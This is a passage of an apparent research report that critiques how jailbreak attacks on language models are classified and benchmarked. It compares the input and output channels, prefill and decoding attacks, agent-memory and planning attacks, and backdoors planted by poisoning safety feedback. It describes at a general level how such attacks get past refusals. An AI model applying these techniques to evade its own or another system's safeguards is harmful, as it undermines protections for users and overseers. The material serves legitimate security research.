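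Anthropic's documented categories for these refusals include cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. The first two are hazards in the MLCommons sense and apply whatever method the attacker used. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a biology classifier for that model in addition to a cybersecurity one. Coverage may therefore vary more by subject and model than by channel.

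Neither document gives catch rates. FAR.AI's tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but they didn't separate the effect of output classifiers from that of the models' training. They also didn't show how well the classifiers stop an attack through the output, although a classifier that runs during generation could act before the output is complete.

### Output controls that Anthropic withdrew in 2026

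A company can also defend the output channel by removing the control that an attack needs. OpenAI and Google made such changes when they restricted what developers could learn from logit bias and fine-tuning. Anthropic's changes in 2026 limited what developers could do to the reply itself.

Anthropic had once encouraged prefilling. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductions, enforcing formats such as JSON, and keeping the model in character during role-play. The company then withdrew prefilling and several other controls on successive models:

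| Control | Models without it | Reason Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling the current reply | Opus 4.6 (5 February) and later models | Newer models rarely need it |
| Changing the temperature or sampling cut-offs | Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Sonnet 5 (30 June) | None stated |
| Switching off the model's reasoning | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (9 June), later Opus 5.5 | None stated |
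| Forcing the model to use a tool | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September), later Opus 5.5 | None stated |

The last control concerns tools, which are outside functions, such as a web search, that the model calls by writing a structured request. A developer who forced the model to call a tool could prevent it from replying in ordinary text, where a refusal would normally go. On the newer models, developers can allow tools or turn them off, but the model decides whether to call one.

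Some of these changes block attacks described earlier, though that doesn't mean they were all made for safety. Without prefilling, the attacker can't write the start of the reply. Fixed sampling settings prevent attackers from searching through hundreds of decoding configurations for one that works. Keeping the reasoning stage on prevents the trick that removed most of GPT-OSS-120B's resistance.

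Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says prefill was dropped because models have become intelligent enough, and good enough at following instructions, that most uses no longer require it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 attributes the removal to "a change to our API" and calls prefill "a significant avenue for misuse in prior models", but doesn't say that misuse was the reason for the change. Removing prefill seems likely to improve safety, but we can only guess that safety was the motive. These pages don't suggest such a motive for the other three controls.

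The changes also apply only to some models. Earlier models still accept prefills, and Anthropic's current guidance covers one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5. An attacker may therefore be able to use prefills by choosing a weaker model.

Withdrawing prefill did not remove every attack that resembles it. A developer can still send an invented conversation in which the model appears to have cooperated already, then ask it to continue. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 remained vulnerable to this, though less so than other models. This is an input attack, because the false history is part of the text the model is given and the model writes the new reply from its first word.

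Anthropic removed prefill from Opus 4.6 but, more surprisingly, kept format constraints. An earlier edition of its release notes, *Claude Platform*, records that structured outputs left beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on 29 January 2026, a week before Opus 4.6 was released. Anthropic now directs developers who relied on prefills or forced tool use to structured outputs, the same kind of feature that EnumAttack exploits on other companies' services. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues had left Claude out of their tests because it lacked such a feature, but this was no longer true when their paper appeared in November.

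## Crossing the dimensions and testing them on hard cases

The channel has two possible values, assistance has three and access has two, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The 18 attacks in the table by Shuoming Zhang and colleagues fill eight of them:

| Channel | Assistance | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Human | – | IJP |
| Input | LLM | AutoDAN | MasterKey, LLM-Fuzzer, PAIR, TAP, StructTransform, DrAttack, Puzzler |
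| Input | None | GCG, SAA | Zulu, Base64 |
| Output | Human | – | – |
| Output | LLM | – | APT, DictAttack |
| Output | None | EnDec, JailMine | EnumAttack |

Seven attacks share one cell, in which a helper model works on the prompt and the target is a black box. This is a practical combination, since commercial services hide their internals and a language model can write prompts cheaply. But the crowding also follows from the totals. Thirteen of the 18 attacks use the input channel, ten use a language model, and 13 need only black-box access. If these labels had nothing to do with one another, the expected number of attacks in the cell would be

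$$18 \times \frac{13}{18} \times \frac{10}{18} \times \frac{13}{18} \approx 5.2$$

so seven is not far above what chance would give.

The totals also explain the empty cells. IJP is the only attack labelled "human", so three of the four human cells had to be empty. The remaining empty cell, for output attacks with LLM help and white-box access, has an expected count of about 0.8. An empty cell in this table is therefore weak evidence that that kind of attack is impossible.

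### The four empty cells

Hand-written prefills belong in the cell for output, human help and black-box access, because writing one doesn't require knowledge of the weights. Struppek and colleagues wrote two of their most effective prefills themselves, so such attacks exist but are missing from the table.

A language model wrote most of the other prefills in that study, and those belong in the same cell as APT and DictAttack. AdaPPA, a prefill attack that relies on specially trained helper models, also belongs there. It appears as a black-box attack in *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, a September 2026 survey of 116 attacks by Mia, Wu and colleagues.

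The cell for output-channel attacks with LLM assistance and white-box access is empty because JailMine's assistance is labeled "none", which is doubtful. APT's evaluator counts as assistance. If JailMine's ranking model and judge do too, its label becomes "LLM" and it fills the cell.

In an output attack with human help and white-box access, a person would run an open-weight model and choose which tokens to force or forbid as the model generates its reply. This is possible, but a program can do the same work much faster, which probably explains why researchers have studied the automated versions instead.

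For the input channel, the equivalent would be a person who examines a model's internals and writes a prompt from what they find. Gradients are lists of millions of numbers, and people can't do much with them unaided. Methods like the one in *JBShield*, which turns directions in the activations into readable words, might make this more practical. None of the 18 attacks works this way, but SAA would fill the cell if its hand-written template counted as human help.

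If the threshold for human assistance is low enough, it also covers SAA, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz (the earlier version of LLM-Fuzzer). Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, recorded whether each of 17 attacks starts from an existing jailbreak prompt, and found that all three need one to narrow the search.

### One attack, several access labels

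The grid also depends on whose access labels it uses. Researchers disagree about SAA, which some call LAA or "adaptive attack", and to a lesser extent about AutoDAN:

| Source | SAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| *JBShield* | Log-probabilities, or transfer | Log-probabilities, or transfer |
| Shuoming Zhang and colleagues | White-box | White-box |
| Zhou and colleagues | White-box and grey-box | White-box, or black-box when transferred |
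| Chu and colleagues | Black-box | White-box |
| Mia and colleagues | Black-box | White-box |

The disagreement is partly because SAA can run with full access, with log-probabilities alone, or by transfer, and each label leaves out at least one of these.

The remaining disagreements come from how the terms are defined. Mia and colleagues define a black-box attack as one without direct access to the target's logits or other internals. They still give that label to GCQ, a suffix search, though they note in the same row that it needs scores or log-probabilities from the target. They label RAILS, another suffix search guided by logits, "white-box". Chu and colleagues describe an attack called AdvPrompter as grey-box in their text, but their table records only whether black-box access is enough, so the entry for AdvPrompter is "no".

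A bigger difference concerns control over decoding. Both surveys label the attack by Huang and colleagues white-box, although it only varies the decoding method and its settings. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues label EnumAttack black-box, although it also works by setting an option that affects the reply. In both cases, the attacker needs no gradients and reads only text. If setting such an option requires white-box access, EnumAttack is mislabeled; otherwise, Huang and colleagues' attack is black-box, and so are prefills. Recording control over decoding separately from knowledge of the model's internals avoids this problem.

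The label can also change with the implementation. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could reproduce EnDec or JailMine through format rules. This would require only black-box access.

The grid contains so few attacks that one or two decisions like these noticeably change how they are spread across it. Relabelling SAA as black-box leaves GCG as the only attack in its cell, and relabelling JailMine's assistance as "LLM" brings the number of occupied cells to nine.

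### Where the reply begins

The line between input and output is less clear than it appears in the table. A prefill counts as output in the interface because it appears in the assistant's reply, but the network processes it like any other context, since nothing in the text records who wrote each token. The markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's are also tokens.

The channel therefore has to depend on what the attacker controls. A workable test is whether the model chooses every token of its new reply under the service's normal settings. If it does, the attack is an input attack. If the attacker fixes some of those tokens, forbids some, or changes how the system selects them, it is an output attack. The test gives these answers for some difficult cases:

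| Attack | Where the attacker writes | Does the model choose every token of the new reply? | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a particular opening | User's message | Yes | Input |
| Assistant markers in the user's text | User's message | Usually | Input |
| Invented earlier replies | Conversation history | Yes | Input |
| Forged reasoning in the prompt | User's message | Yes | Input |
| Prefilled reasoning or answer | The new reply | No | Output |
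| Required format | Format rules | Only where the rules leave a choice | Output |

Chat-template tricks come closest to the boundary between user-message attacks and prefill attacks. In the survey by Mia and colleagues, an attack called SIJ puts the markers of an assistant's turn into the user's message, and Virtual Context uses a special token to make it look as if an agreeing reply has already begun. If the service treats such text as real markers, the model can receive almost the same tokens as it would with a prefill.

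"Input" is still the more useful label because the attacker has changed only the user's message. A service can defend against the attack by treating markers in that message as ordinary text, but refusing prefills would not help. The service usually also adds its own marker after the message, so the model starts a new reply from the first word.

The distinction between a prompt and a prefill disappears when an attacker runs an open-weight model on raw text. The model receives a single string with no separate fields for the user and the assistant. The attacker writes the whole string, including the start of the reply, so its last few words can be described as either a prompt or a prefill.

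In a conversation over several turns, each reply is output when the model writes it and input from then on. An attack such as Crescendo works toward its goal over a series of messages, drawing out early replies that help with later ones. The attacker only types messages, so this is an input attack. Response Attack inserts mildly harmful replies that the model never gave. This is also an input attack, but it needs a service that lets the caller write the conversation history, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The classification would label both attacks "input" and "black-box", so it doesn't show who could carry out each one.

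Forged reasoning can go through either channel. H-CoT puts an imitation of the model's reasoning into the prompt to make the model act as if it had already decided to comply. Struppek and colleagues put similar text into the reasoning stage of the reply. The wording could be the same in both cases, but a model that reads forged reasoning in a prompt still writes its own reasoning afterwards and may notice the problem, while a model with prefilled reasoning continues from the attacker's text.

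Damianakis and Psounis (2026) make a similar distinction in *PIAtlas*, a taxonomy of prompt injections. They class faking the assistant's earlier words as imitating a trusted source, and dictating its next words as "output coercion". The attacker does both by adding words to the model's context, and the model can still ignore a demand for particular output, so this report classifies output coercion as a kind of input manipulation.

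Zhou and colleagues use the distinction differently again. They ask which weakness an attack exploits, and they put GCG, SAA and H-CoT among the attacks on the generation of output, because all three rely on the model continuing from a compliant opening without going back to correct it. Their formula for these attacks nevertheless adds something to the request:

$$S(x) = x \oplus \Delta(x)$$

Here $x$ is the request and $\Delta(x)$ is the attacker's addition. GCG changes the input to exploit a weakness in how the model produces output. The survey and the classification give the same explanation of how GCG works, though one associates it with output and the other calls it an input attack.

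### Attacks that use both channels

Some attacks use both the input and output channels, so neither value alone can describe them. Adding "both" as a third value would increase the grid to 18 cells and still wouldn't distinguish the quite different ways attacks can use the two channels.

DictAttack needs both of its parts, so blocking either channel stops it. Combining AutoDAN-Turbo's prompt with EnumAttack's format joins two attacks that each work alone, so blocking one channel leaves the other attack working.

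Labeling the components separately would be more informative. AutoDAN-Turbo is an input attack with LLM help, EnumAttack is an output attack with no help, and both use black-box access. A note could then record whether the components depend on each other. DictAttack would also need a note on timing, since one version sends the two parts in separate turns.

Other taxonomies already allow more than one label. Zhou and colleagues assign composite attacks to several categories, so PAIR counts both as a search through persuasive styles and as a way of lengthening the context. Damianakis and Psounis labelled individual stretches of text within an attack. They divided prompt-injection techniques into six classes and applied these to 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks. Only 38.3% of the templates belonged to a single class, and the median template belonged to two. Output coercion appeared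 alone in just 3 of the 391 templates that used it.

Those figures cover techniques within the input channel, so they don't measure how often attackers combine the input and output channels. They suggest, though, that a single label leaves out much of how a typical attack works.

### Attacks that change the model

Input attacks change the text given to the network, and most output attacks change how its scores are used. Fine-tuning and edits to the weights or activations change the network itself. After such a change, the attacker can send a plain harmful request with default settings and receive an answer.

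Mia and colleagues include several such attacks in their survey. ORTHO finds a direction associated with refusal in the model's activations and removes it. SABER adds adjustments between the network's layers, which somewhat weakens the model's reasoning. Another trains the model in two stages on harmless material, after which it no longer refuses reliably. Before the model is released, an attacker can also corrupt about 5% of the human feedback that its developers use for safety training. This creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later.

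Attacks that change the model itself, such as fine-tuning, need a third channel, which could be called "model". Changing the logits doesn't make them output attacks, because every successful jailbreak does that, including a GCG suffix. Testing whether the model chooses every token doesn't classify them correctly either. A fine-tuned model chooses all of its own tokens, so fine-tuning would count as an input attack even though the prompt is unchanged.

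Adding that channel would also cover attacks in which someone publishes a modified model and others download it in good faith. Checking the prompt and the decoding settings would reveal nothing unusual, because the attacker changed the model before others downloaded it.

### Documents, tools, memory and images

Many language models now work as agents that plan tasks, call tools, store notes in memory and sometimes exchange messages with other agents. An attacker can hide instructions in a document or a tool's result, which the agent may read while working for someone else. This is by definition an input attack, because the instructions are part of the text given to the model. But the input label doesn't identify the attacker, since it covers both PAIR attacks, where the user is the attacker, and instructions hidden in a web page, where the user may be the victim.

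Mia and colleagues separate the entry vector, which is the route by which an attack arrives, from the objective. The entry vector might be a user's message, a retrieved document, a tool's result, the agent's memory or a message from another agent. The objective might be to get around a safety policy, steal data or make the agent do something unauthorized. They count a prompt injection as a jailbreak only if it gets around an explicit safety policy, so hidden text that makes a shopping agent recommend a different product would not qualify.

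The access label "black-box" doesn't distinguish a customer with an account from someone who has published a web page and never contacts the service.

Agents also make "input" and "output" relative terms. A plan is the output of one model call and part of the input to the next, and one agent's output can be another's input. Mia and colleagues tested this on harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, with an agent whose answers came from Llama 3.1 8B. TRACE attacks the agent's planning by breaking up the task, and MINJA uses ordinary queries to plant false records in the agent's memory.

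| Condition | Harmful final answers | What happened inside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 13.5% | 26.0% of plans unsafe |
| TRACE | 11.5% | 91.5% of plans unsafe |
| TRACE, with the Self-Eval defence | 0% | 93.6% of plans unsafe |
| MINJA | 17.3% | 93.2% of memory content unsafe |

TRACE made nearly all the plans unsafe but seems to have had no effect on the final answers. The percentages match a test of 52 tasks, in which case the final results with and without the attack differ by one task. A defence that eliminated harmful final answers did not change the plans. Similarly, MINJA's planted records were retrieved from memory every time, while harmful final answers increased by about two tasks.

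An unsafe plan does no harm if the agent never acts on it, so the 91.5% isn't comparable to an attack success rate for harmful text. The results also come from one small model and were scored by an automated judge. They still show that a label for an agent attack has to specify which model call it refers to, since an earlier step may be harmful even when the final answer is harmless.

Images are a simpler problem. The definition of input manipulation refers to text, so it excludes them. Damianakis and Psounis treat readable words in an image as ordinary text that arrives by a different route, but leave out images whose pixels have been altered without adding a readable instruction. Zhou and colleagues exclude all images because such attacks exploit parts of a model that text-only systems don't have. Defining input as anything the model is given would be enough to classify image attacks by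 channel. An image optimized with a model's gradients would then be a white-box input attack, like a GCG suffix.

### Six families and two principles

The six family names have a different weakness, because they mix two separate properties that every attack has. Five describe how someone makes or disguises a prompt, while the sixth, "output-based", describes where the attack acts.

If the output attacks were sorted into the first five families, they would fall into different ones. JailMine searches through candidate openings, much as an optimization-based attack searches through suffixes. DictAttack splits up the request, as DrAttack does in the linguistics-based family. EnumAttack uses a fixed format that people designed, so it is closest to a manually designed prompt. Grouping the output attacks in a sixth family hides these differences, while the input attacks remain divided into five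 families.

For the most part, the table's families are only headings, and the channel, assistance and access columns classify the attacks. Each of these columns applies one question to all 18 attacks, and none of the answers depends on the family names, so the three columns would still be usable without the family column.

Shuoming Zhang and colleagues present the families as a taxonomy, and the families contain information that the three columns lack. For example, PAIR and Puzzler work quite differently, but they share a cell with five other attacks, and only the family column separates them.

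Other researchers have sorted attacks more consistently. Damianakis and Psounis, for example, base every class on a part of the injected text that the attacker can change without changing the request. They also state when they would add a class or merge two.

Chu and colleagues first ask whether an attack alters the original question and then, if it does, how it produces the new prompt. This gives five families of attacks that alter the question and a sixth, "parameter-based", for attacks that leave it alone and change the decoding. Asking in this order keeps the division logical, but the sixth family is too narrow to include a prefill, which leaves the question alone without changing any sampling parameter. The scheme also doesn't account for EnumAttack, which moves the question out of the prompt and into the output format.

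The simplest way to fix the original table is to drop the sixth family and give every attack a separate entry for its technique. DictAttack could then have the same technique as DrAttack and the same channel as EnumAttack.

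## What other taxonomies and benchmarks leave out

Shuoming Zhang and colleagues describe output-based attacks as an emerging category, and their table can give the impression that nobody had classified such attacks before. In fact, others had. A survey, *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024), covers attacks that change the generation settings and attacks that force the model to produce particular tokens. Where output attacks end up in a classification depends on what it sorts by:

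| Classification | What it sorts attacks by | Place for output attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* | How the attacker builds the attack | A logits-based class, shared with some input attacks |
| Chu and colleagues | Whether the question changes, then how the attacker makes the new prompt | A family for generation parameters, with one attack |
| Hong and colleagues | Access to the model, then technique | Split between branches, since EnDec is white-box and EnumAttack is black-box |
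| Zhou and colleagues | The weakness the attack exploits | None of the five output attacks appears |

The first of these surveys lists its logits-based class alongside gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and changes to the prompt. Researchers knew about output attacks but had rarely grouped them as one kind.

### One decoding attack among 17

Chu and colleagues published the final version of their study as *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Its generation-parameter family contains only one attack, which varies the decoding method and its settings. They acknowledge that such attacks are few but argue that the mechanism is different enough to need its own category.

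The researchers tested 17 attacks on up to nine models, using 160 questions in 16 categories that AI companies' policies forbid. They ran the decoding attack only on the five smaller open-weight models, where its average attack success rate (ASR) was 68%, third behind SAA (85%) and AutoDAN (70%).

That ranking favors the decoding attack because it had more attempts than some of the others. The researchers generated 50 responses to each question, one per setting, and counted the attack as successful if any of them succeeded. For the other attacks, they generated one response per candidate prompt. The comparison is fairer to attacks such as PAIR, which could revise their prompts up to 50 times, than to fixed attacks such as Base64, which had only one attempt.

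The choice of questions matters even more. Without any attack, the models already answered 42% of the questions on average. The results for Llama 3.1 show how this affects the decoding attack:

| Category of question | Plain question | Varied decoding settings |
|---|---|---|
| AI usage disclosure | 100% | 83% |
| Impersonation | 90% | 87% |
| Political activities | 90% | 83% |
| Safety filter bypass | 10% | 77% |
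| Physical harm | 0% | 30% |
| Illegal activities | 0% | 7% |
| Disinformation | 0% | 0% |
| Terrorist content | 10% | 0% |

The attack averaged 44% on Llama 3.1, but much of that came from questions the model would have answered anyway. The attack helped a lot with requests about bypassing safety filters and hardly at all with several of the most serious categories. Oddly, the best of 50 responses sometimes did worse than a single ordinary answer. With ten questions per category and an automated judge, small differences probably mean little.

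An earlier version of the study also reports running times and prompt lengths. The decoding attack took an average of 341 minutes for all 160 questions, compared with 2,162 minutes for GCG. Its prompts averaged 15 tokens, compared with 677 for the hand-written jailbreaks, but the attacker sends each question 50 times, which adds up to about 740 prompt tokens per question, not counting the replies.

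Chu and colleagues then tested eight defences and reported results for every attack except this one. The omission matters because it is hard to predict how well the attack would have worked. A filter trained to recognize jailbreak wording would find none, since the question is unchanged, but a filter that checks for harmful requests would receive the request in plain language.

### Sorting attacks by the weakness they exploit

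Zhou and colleagues sort 43 attacks by four weaknesses that they exploit. A model may have had little safety training on a certain form of text, may follow patterns of human behaviour such as deference to authority, may lose track of the harmful part of a long prompt, or may continue from a compliant opening without reconsidering it. They call the last weakness prefix dependency.

The survey's 43 attacks don't include EnDec, JailMine, APT, EnumAttack or DictAttack. Zhou and colleagues describe jailbreaking as the manipulation of prompts, which is a more likely reason for the gap than publication dates, since the survey covers papers from 2023 to 2025 and at least the first four attacks had appeared by then.

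Their scheme could include some output attacks with little change. A prefill fits prefix dependency at least as well as a GCG suffix does. Changing the temperature fits none of the four weaknesses, because it doesn't require a particular opening or a change to the prompt.

Zhou and colleagues warn that new features of commercial services could create new attacks, but their examples are features that reveal information, such as confidence scores for retrieved documents. Structured output poses a different risk because it gives attackers control over the reply.

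### An audit of 932 papers

Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, measured how much attention different attacks receive. They took 932 papers, dated 2023 to the first half of 2026, from a database of language-model security research. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the attacks named in each paper, and the researchers merged different names for the same attack, leaving 2,521 attack groups.

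That total isn't a count of distinct, working attacks. For example, GCG and the "adversarial suffix" it produces count as separate groups, and the researchers later discarded 161 groups because they were out of scope or weren't attacks.

The papers mentioned types of attack 3,658 times:

| Category | Mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 2,869 | 78.4% |
| Prompt injection | 472 | 12.9% |
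| Service disruption | 134 | 3.7% |
| Information disclosure | 101 | 2.8% |
| Decoding manipulation | 82 | 2.2% |

Another 2,465 mentions concerned methods for finding attacks, such as GCG and PAIR. Iyer and colleagues keep these separate because the same search method can produce different kinds of attack. The assistance dimension similarly separates who or what helps with an attack from where the attack acts.

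The 82 mentions of decoding manipulation are only a rough measure of the output channel. Besides forced tokens and controlled decoding, the category includes attacks that steer a model's activations, remove its refusal direction or interfere with how a system routes requests. Activation steering alone accounts for 30 of the category's 62 attack groups.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the researchers told Gemini to look for attacks carried out through the target model's "input interface" that need no access to its weights. Gemini may therefore have skipped output attacks that it would have found with a broader instruction. Output attacks appear to be a small part of the literature, but their true share could be somewhat higher or lower than 2.2%.

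Decoding manipulation is also growing quickly as a category. Papers presented the attack as their own invention in 41.5% of its mentions, the highest rate of the five categories, compared with 21.9% for jailbreaking.

### What six benchmarks test

Iyer and colleagues made a grid to see which attacks benchmarks cover. Its four rows are the attacker's aims: getting harmful content, taking over a system or its tools, extracting private information and disrupting a service. Its six columns are the defences an attack gets around, such as alignment training, input filters or protections inside the model.

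HarmBench, a collection of 18 attack methods, covers four of the 24 cells, all in the row for harmful content. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents against hidden instructions, cover two more. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add none. At least 18 cells therefore have no test in any of the six benchmarks. If a cell needs more than a few methods to count as covered, 20 cells are uncovered.

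InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same pair of cells, although Iyer and colleagues write that the three main benchmarks have no cells in common. The third benchmark, HarmBench, shares no cells with either.

The count of 18 untested cells out of 24 overstates the gap for jailbreaks. HarmBench covers four of the six cells in the row for harmful content. The two it misses are for harmful content obtained through hidden instructions and through the model's internals, where the researchers place changes to the logits. Most of the other untested cells concern different threats, such as running up a company's computing bill.

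Coverage also looks better when measured by known attack types, because the covered cells contain about 80% of the 507 types in the researchers' taxonomy. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells, since an area may have few known attacks only because few people have studied it. That is a reasonable argument, but counting cells gives equal weight to cells that may differ greatly in importance.

This grid lists no known attacks in some cells. One of these cells is extracting private information through hidden instructions, even though InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for this. An empty cell may therefore reflect how the researchers labelled an attack rather than whether anyone has tried it.

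Iyer and colleagues argue that the untested cells matter because suppressing refusal logits has an attack success rate of 96% on AdvBench, compared with 69% for GCG. The 96% comes from JailMine, which is hard to compare with GCG because it makes many tries per request. Still, the benchmarks do omit an effective attack.

### How reliable the audit is

The researchers checked both the extraction and the labels:

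| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacks Gemini found in 13 papers | 76 of 85, with no false finds |
| Gemini's labels judged correct by experts | 92.0% of 200 |
| Two experts chose the same cell of the grid | 86.1% of 115 |
| Two experts chose the same one of 507 types | 70.4% of 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini chose the same aim | 94.5% of 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini chose the same cell | 80.5% of 200 |
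| Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini chose the same type | 63.0% of 200 |

The 92.0% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 87.4% to 95.0%, but it also depends on how strict the expert is. Of the two experts who labelled the smaller sample, one accepted 92% of Gemini's labels and the other accepted 72%, often preferring a more specific type. All ten decoding manipulation labels in the check were correct, but with so few examples, the true accuracy for this type could still be as low as about 72%.

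The nine attacks that Gemini missed were all lesser known, so the audit may undercount new or obscure techniques. The collection of papers is also incomplete. It contained only 8 of the 26 relevant attack papers that another survey cites, although other papers in the collection described the techniques from the missing 18.

These errors affect the attack counts more than the finding about benchmarks, because the researchers decided which cells each benchmark covered by reading its documentation themselves, not by relying on Gemini's extraction.

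The audit also found that researchers often use different names for the same attack. GCG appears under 29 names in 376 papers, and AutoDAN under 11 names in 259. This makes it easy to miss results or count one attack several times.

### Why a list of prompts can't hold every attack

Many benchmarks store attacks as prompts, which is convenient because anyone can send the same text to a new model and compare the results. It works for a translated request or a finished GCG suffix. An output attack needs additional information, and sometimes a program that runs alongside the model:

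| Attack | What someone needs in order to repeat it |
|---|---|
| Base64 or a finished GCG suffix | The prompt |
| Invented conversation history | The full list of messages |
| Prefill | The prompt and the opening of the reply |
| Varied decoding settings | The prompt and the settings |
| EnumAttack | The prompt and the required format |
| JailMine | The prompt and a program that changes the logits during generation |

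Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, ran into this limitation when they built a dataset for testing judges. They combined 60 harmful questions with 11 attack methods to make 660 attacks, but left out the attack that varies decoding settings and the one that forces particular tokens, calling such methods unsuitable for an attack dataset. They don't explain further, but neither attack can be stored as a prompt alone.

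The exclusion is more surprising here than in a benchmark of models, because a judge needs only the question and the model's answer. Qingjia Huang and colleagues could have used output attacks on an open-weight model to produce answers and stored the text. Instead, they sent the 660 attacks to GPT-4o mini, removed obvious refusals and labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand. Their judge agreed with 321 of the 330 labels (97.27%).

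That accuracy may not carry over to output attacks. Qingjia Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks add irrelevant material to answers, which can mislead a judge. When an attacker forces an answer into a format, the answer might contain the attacker's own restatement of the request and agreement to help. A judge that has never seen such answers could mistake this text for compliance, even if the model added nothing harmful.

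Storage explains only part of the gap in benchmarks. HarmBench includes methods for running attacks on a model, not just finished prompts, but it still has no decoding attack. *JailbreakRadar* includes one, but leaves the results for that attack blank for the four models accessed through a company's service, which shows a practical difficulty. A benchmark has to report such blanks separately so that untested models aren't counted as having resisted the attack.

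### The case for testing only prompts

In version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak methodology, Maple and colleagues cover only attacks that an ordinary user can carry out with a single prompt. They exclude conversations over several turns, other languages, tampering with training, flaws in the surrounding infrastructure, instructions hidden in documents or tool results, and attacks that depend mainly on deceiving people. Decoding attacks aren't on their list of exclusions, but the limit to a single prompt excludes them too.

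Benchmarks that leave out poisoned training data and attacks on tools do so mainly to make the cause of a failure clear. If a benchmark mixed these with jailbreak prompts, a bad score could reflect either the model's response to prompts or the way someone set up the system, and developers would need a different fix for each. Conversations are also harder to repeat than single prompts because each message may depend on the model's earlier replies.

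Maple and colleagues also want auditors to be able to check why a benchmark includes some attacks and not others. They argue that informal collections contain too many famous role-play prompts and too few less visible techniques. If a new release of a benchmark contains a different mix of attacks, a model's score can improve without the model becoming safer.

To prevent this, they sort prompts into four families and plan to sample across them. Perturbation changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Encoding abuse hides the request in another representation. Overt carriers tell the model to ignore its rules or adopt a persona. Composition and ordering covers prompts that depend on how their parts are combined and ordered.

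The document covers prompts well, with some gaps. One of its six requirements is to cover the major ways of manipulating a prompt, with translation as an example, but its stated scope excludes attacks in other languages. The Zulu attack therefore seems to be both required and out of scope.

The boundary with output attacks is clearer. StructTransform could qualify because its JSON is in the prompt, but EnumAttack is an output attack and so is out of scope. A company could score well on the finished benchmark and still be vulnerable to attack by any developer who can set an output format. The score would still be correct, but the company would need another test before offering structured output.

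Maple and colleagues haven't released model scores with this version. They explain that judges may be less accurate on some kinds of attack than on others, and that an overall accuracy figure can hide this. *JailMeter* leaves out output attacks, which is an example of the same problem.

### One label or several

MLCommons requires each prompt to have exactly one label at the lowest level of its taxonomy. This keeps the statistics simple because every prompt counts once, the category counts add up to the total, and two organizations can compare their success rates for the same category. If a prompt could belong to two categories, adding it would change both scores.

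The drawback is that someone has to decide which technique matters most. SAA combines a hand-written template, which looks like an overt carrier, with a searched suffix, which looks like a perturbation. Which matters more depends on the target model, but the attack has to have the same label for every model.

Maple and colleagues leave prompts in which no technique clearly dominates for a later version. This makes the remaining labels more consistent but removes some of the combined attacks that have worked best in other studies.

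Asking several questions about each attack avoids some of these choices. Classifying by channel, assistance and access usually gives one answer to each question, so an attack can still have a single place in the grid. MLCommons could keep its technique labels and record the other properties alongside them.

Results from *JailbreakRadar* show why the extra information is useful. Besides putting each attack in a family, Chu and colleagues recorded whether it starts from an existing jailbreak prompt, which they call a seed. They then tested the attacks with Prompt Guard, a small filter from Meta that looks for jailbreak prompts:

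| Attack | Family | Needs a seed | ASR without a defence | ASR with Prompt Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | Heuristic | Yes | 87% | 0% |
| GPTFuzz | Heuristic | Yes | 58% | 1% |
| MasterKey | Fine-tuning | Yes | 56% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | Fine-tuning | No | 34% | 29% |
| PAIR | Feedback | No | 64% | 56% |
| GCG | Feedback | No | 57% | 12% |

MasterKey and AdvPrompter belong to the same family, but the filter stopped MasterKey and not AdvPrompter. Whether an attack needed a seed predicted the result better than its family did. GCG is a partial exception because it needs no seed but still lost most of its success. A benchmark that recorded only each attack's family would not show this pattern.

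Several labels also make it possible to look for connections between properties. Zhou and colleagues calculated correlations between the weaknesses in their survey and practical features of the attacks. Five of their 43 attacks exploit prefix dependency with white-box access, and four of those five use unnatural text. Only four of the other 38 attacks do. The correlation is

$$\phi = \frac{4 \times 34 - 1 \times 4}{\sqrt{5 \times 38 \times 8 \times 35}} \approx 0.57$$

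This fits how gradient-guided searches such as GCG work. Zhou and colleagues caution that many attacks build on earlier ones, so the 43 aren't independent examples.

Their scheme also shows the drawback of allowing several labels for the same property. They assign PAIR to two weaknesses but cannot measure how much of its success comes from each. If a benchmark counted PAIR's results in both categories, a defence against one weakness might appear to help with the other.

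More questions also create more chances to disagree. Suppose two people agree on the channel 98% of the time, on assistance 95% of the time and on access 90% of the time. If their disagreements are independent, they agree on all three only

$$0.98 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.84$$

or 84% of the time. These numbers are invented, but the confusion over SAA's access label suggests that such disagreements are common.

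A single detailed label isn't necessarily easier to reproduce. In the audit by Iyer and colleagues, two AI models agreed more often on a cell defined by two properties than on one of 507 detailed types. When they disagreed on the cell, they usually agreed about the attacker's aim and differed over the technique. MLCommons bases its whole taxonomy on technique. Its taxonomy has fewer categories and explicit rules, so agreement may well be better there, but the audit suggests that technique is the hardest part to get right.

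The most practical approach for a benchmark is probably to give each attack one technique label for calculating scores, and to record channel, assistance and access separately. Scores would stay comparable between releases, and readers could still see if every attack in the test used the prompt.
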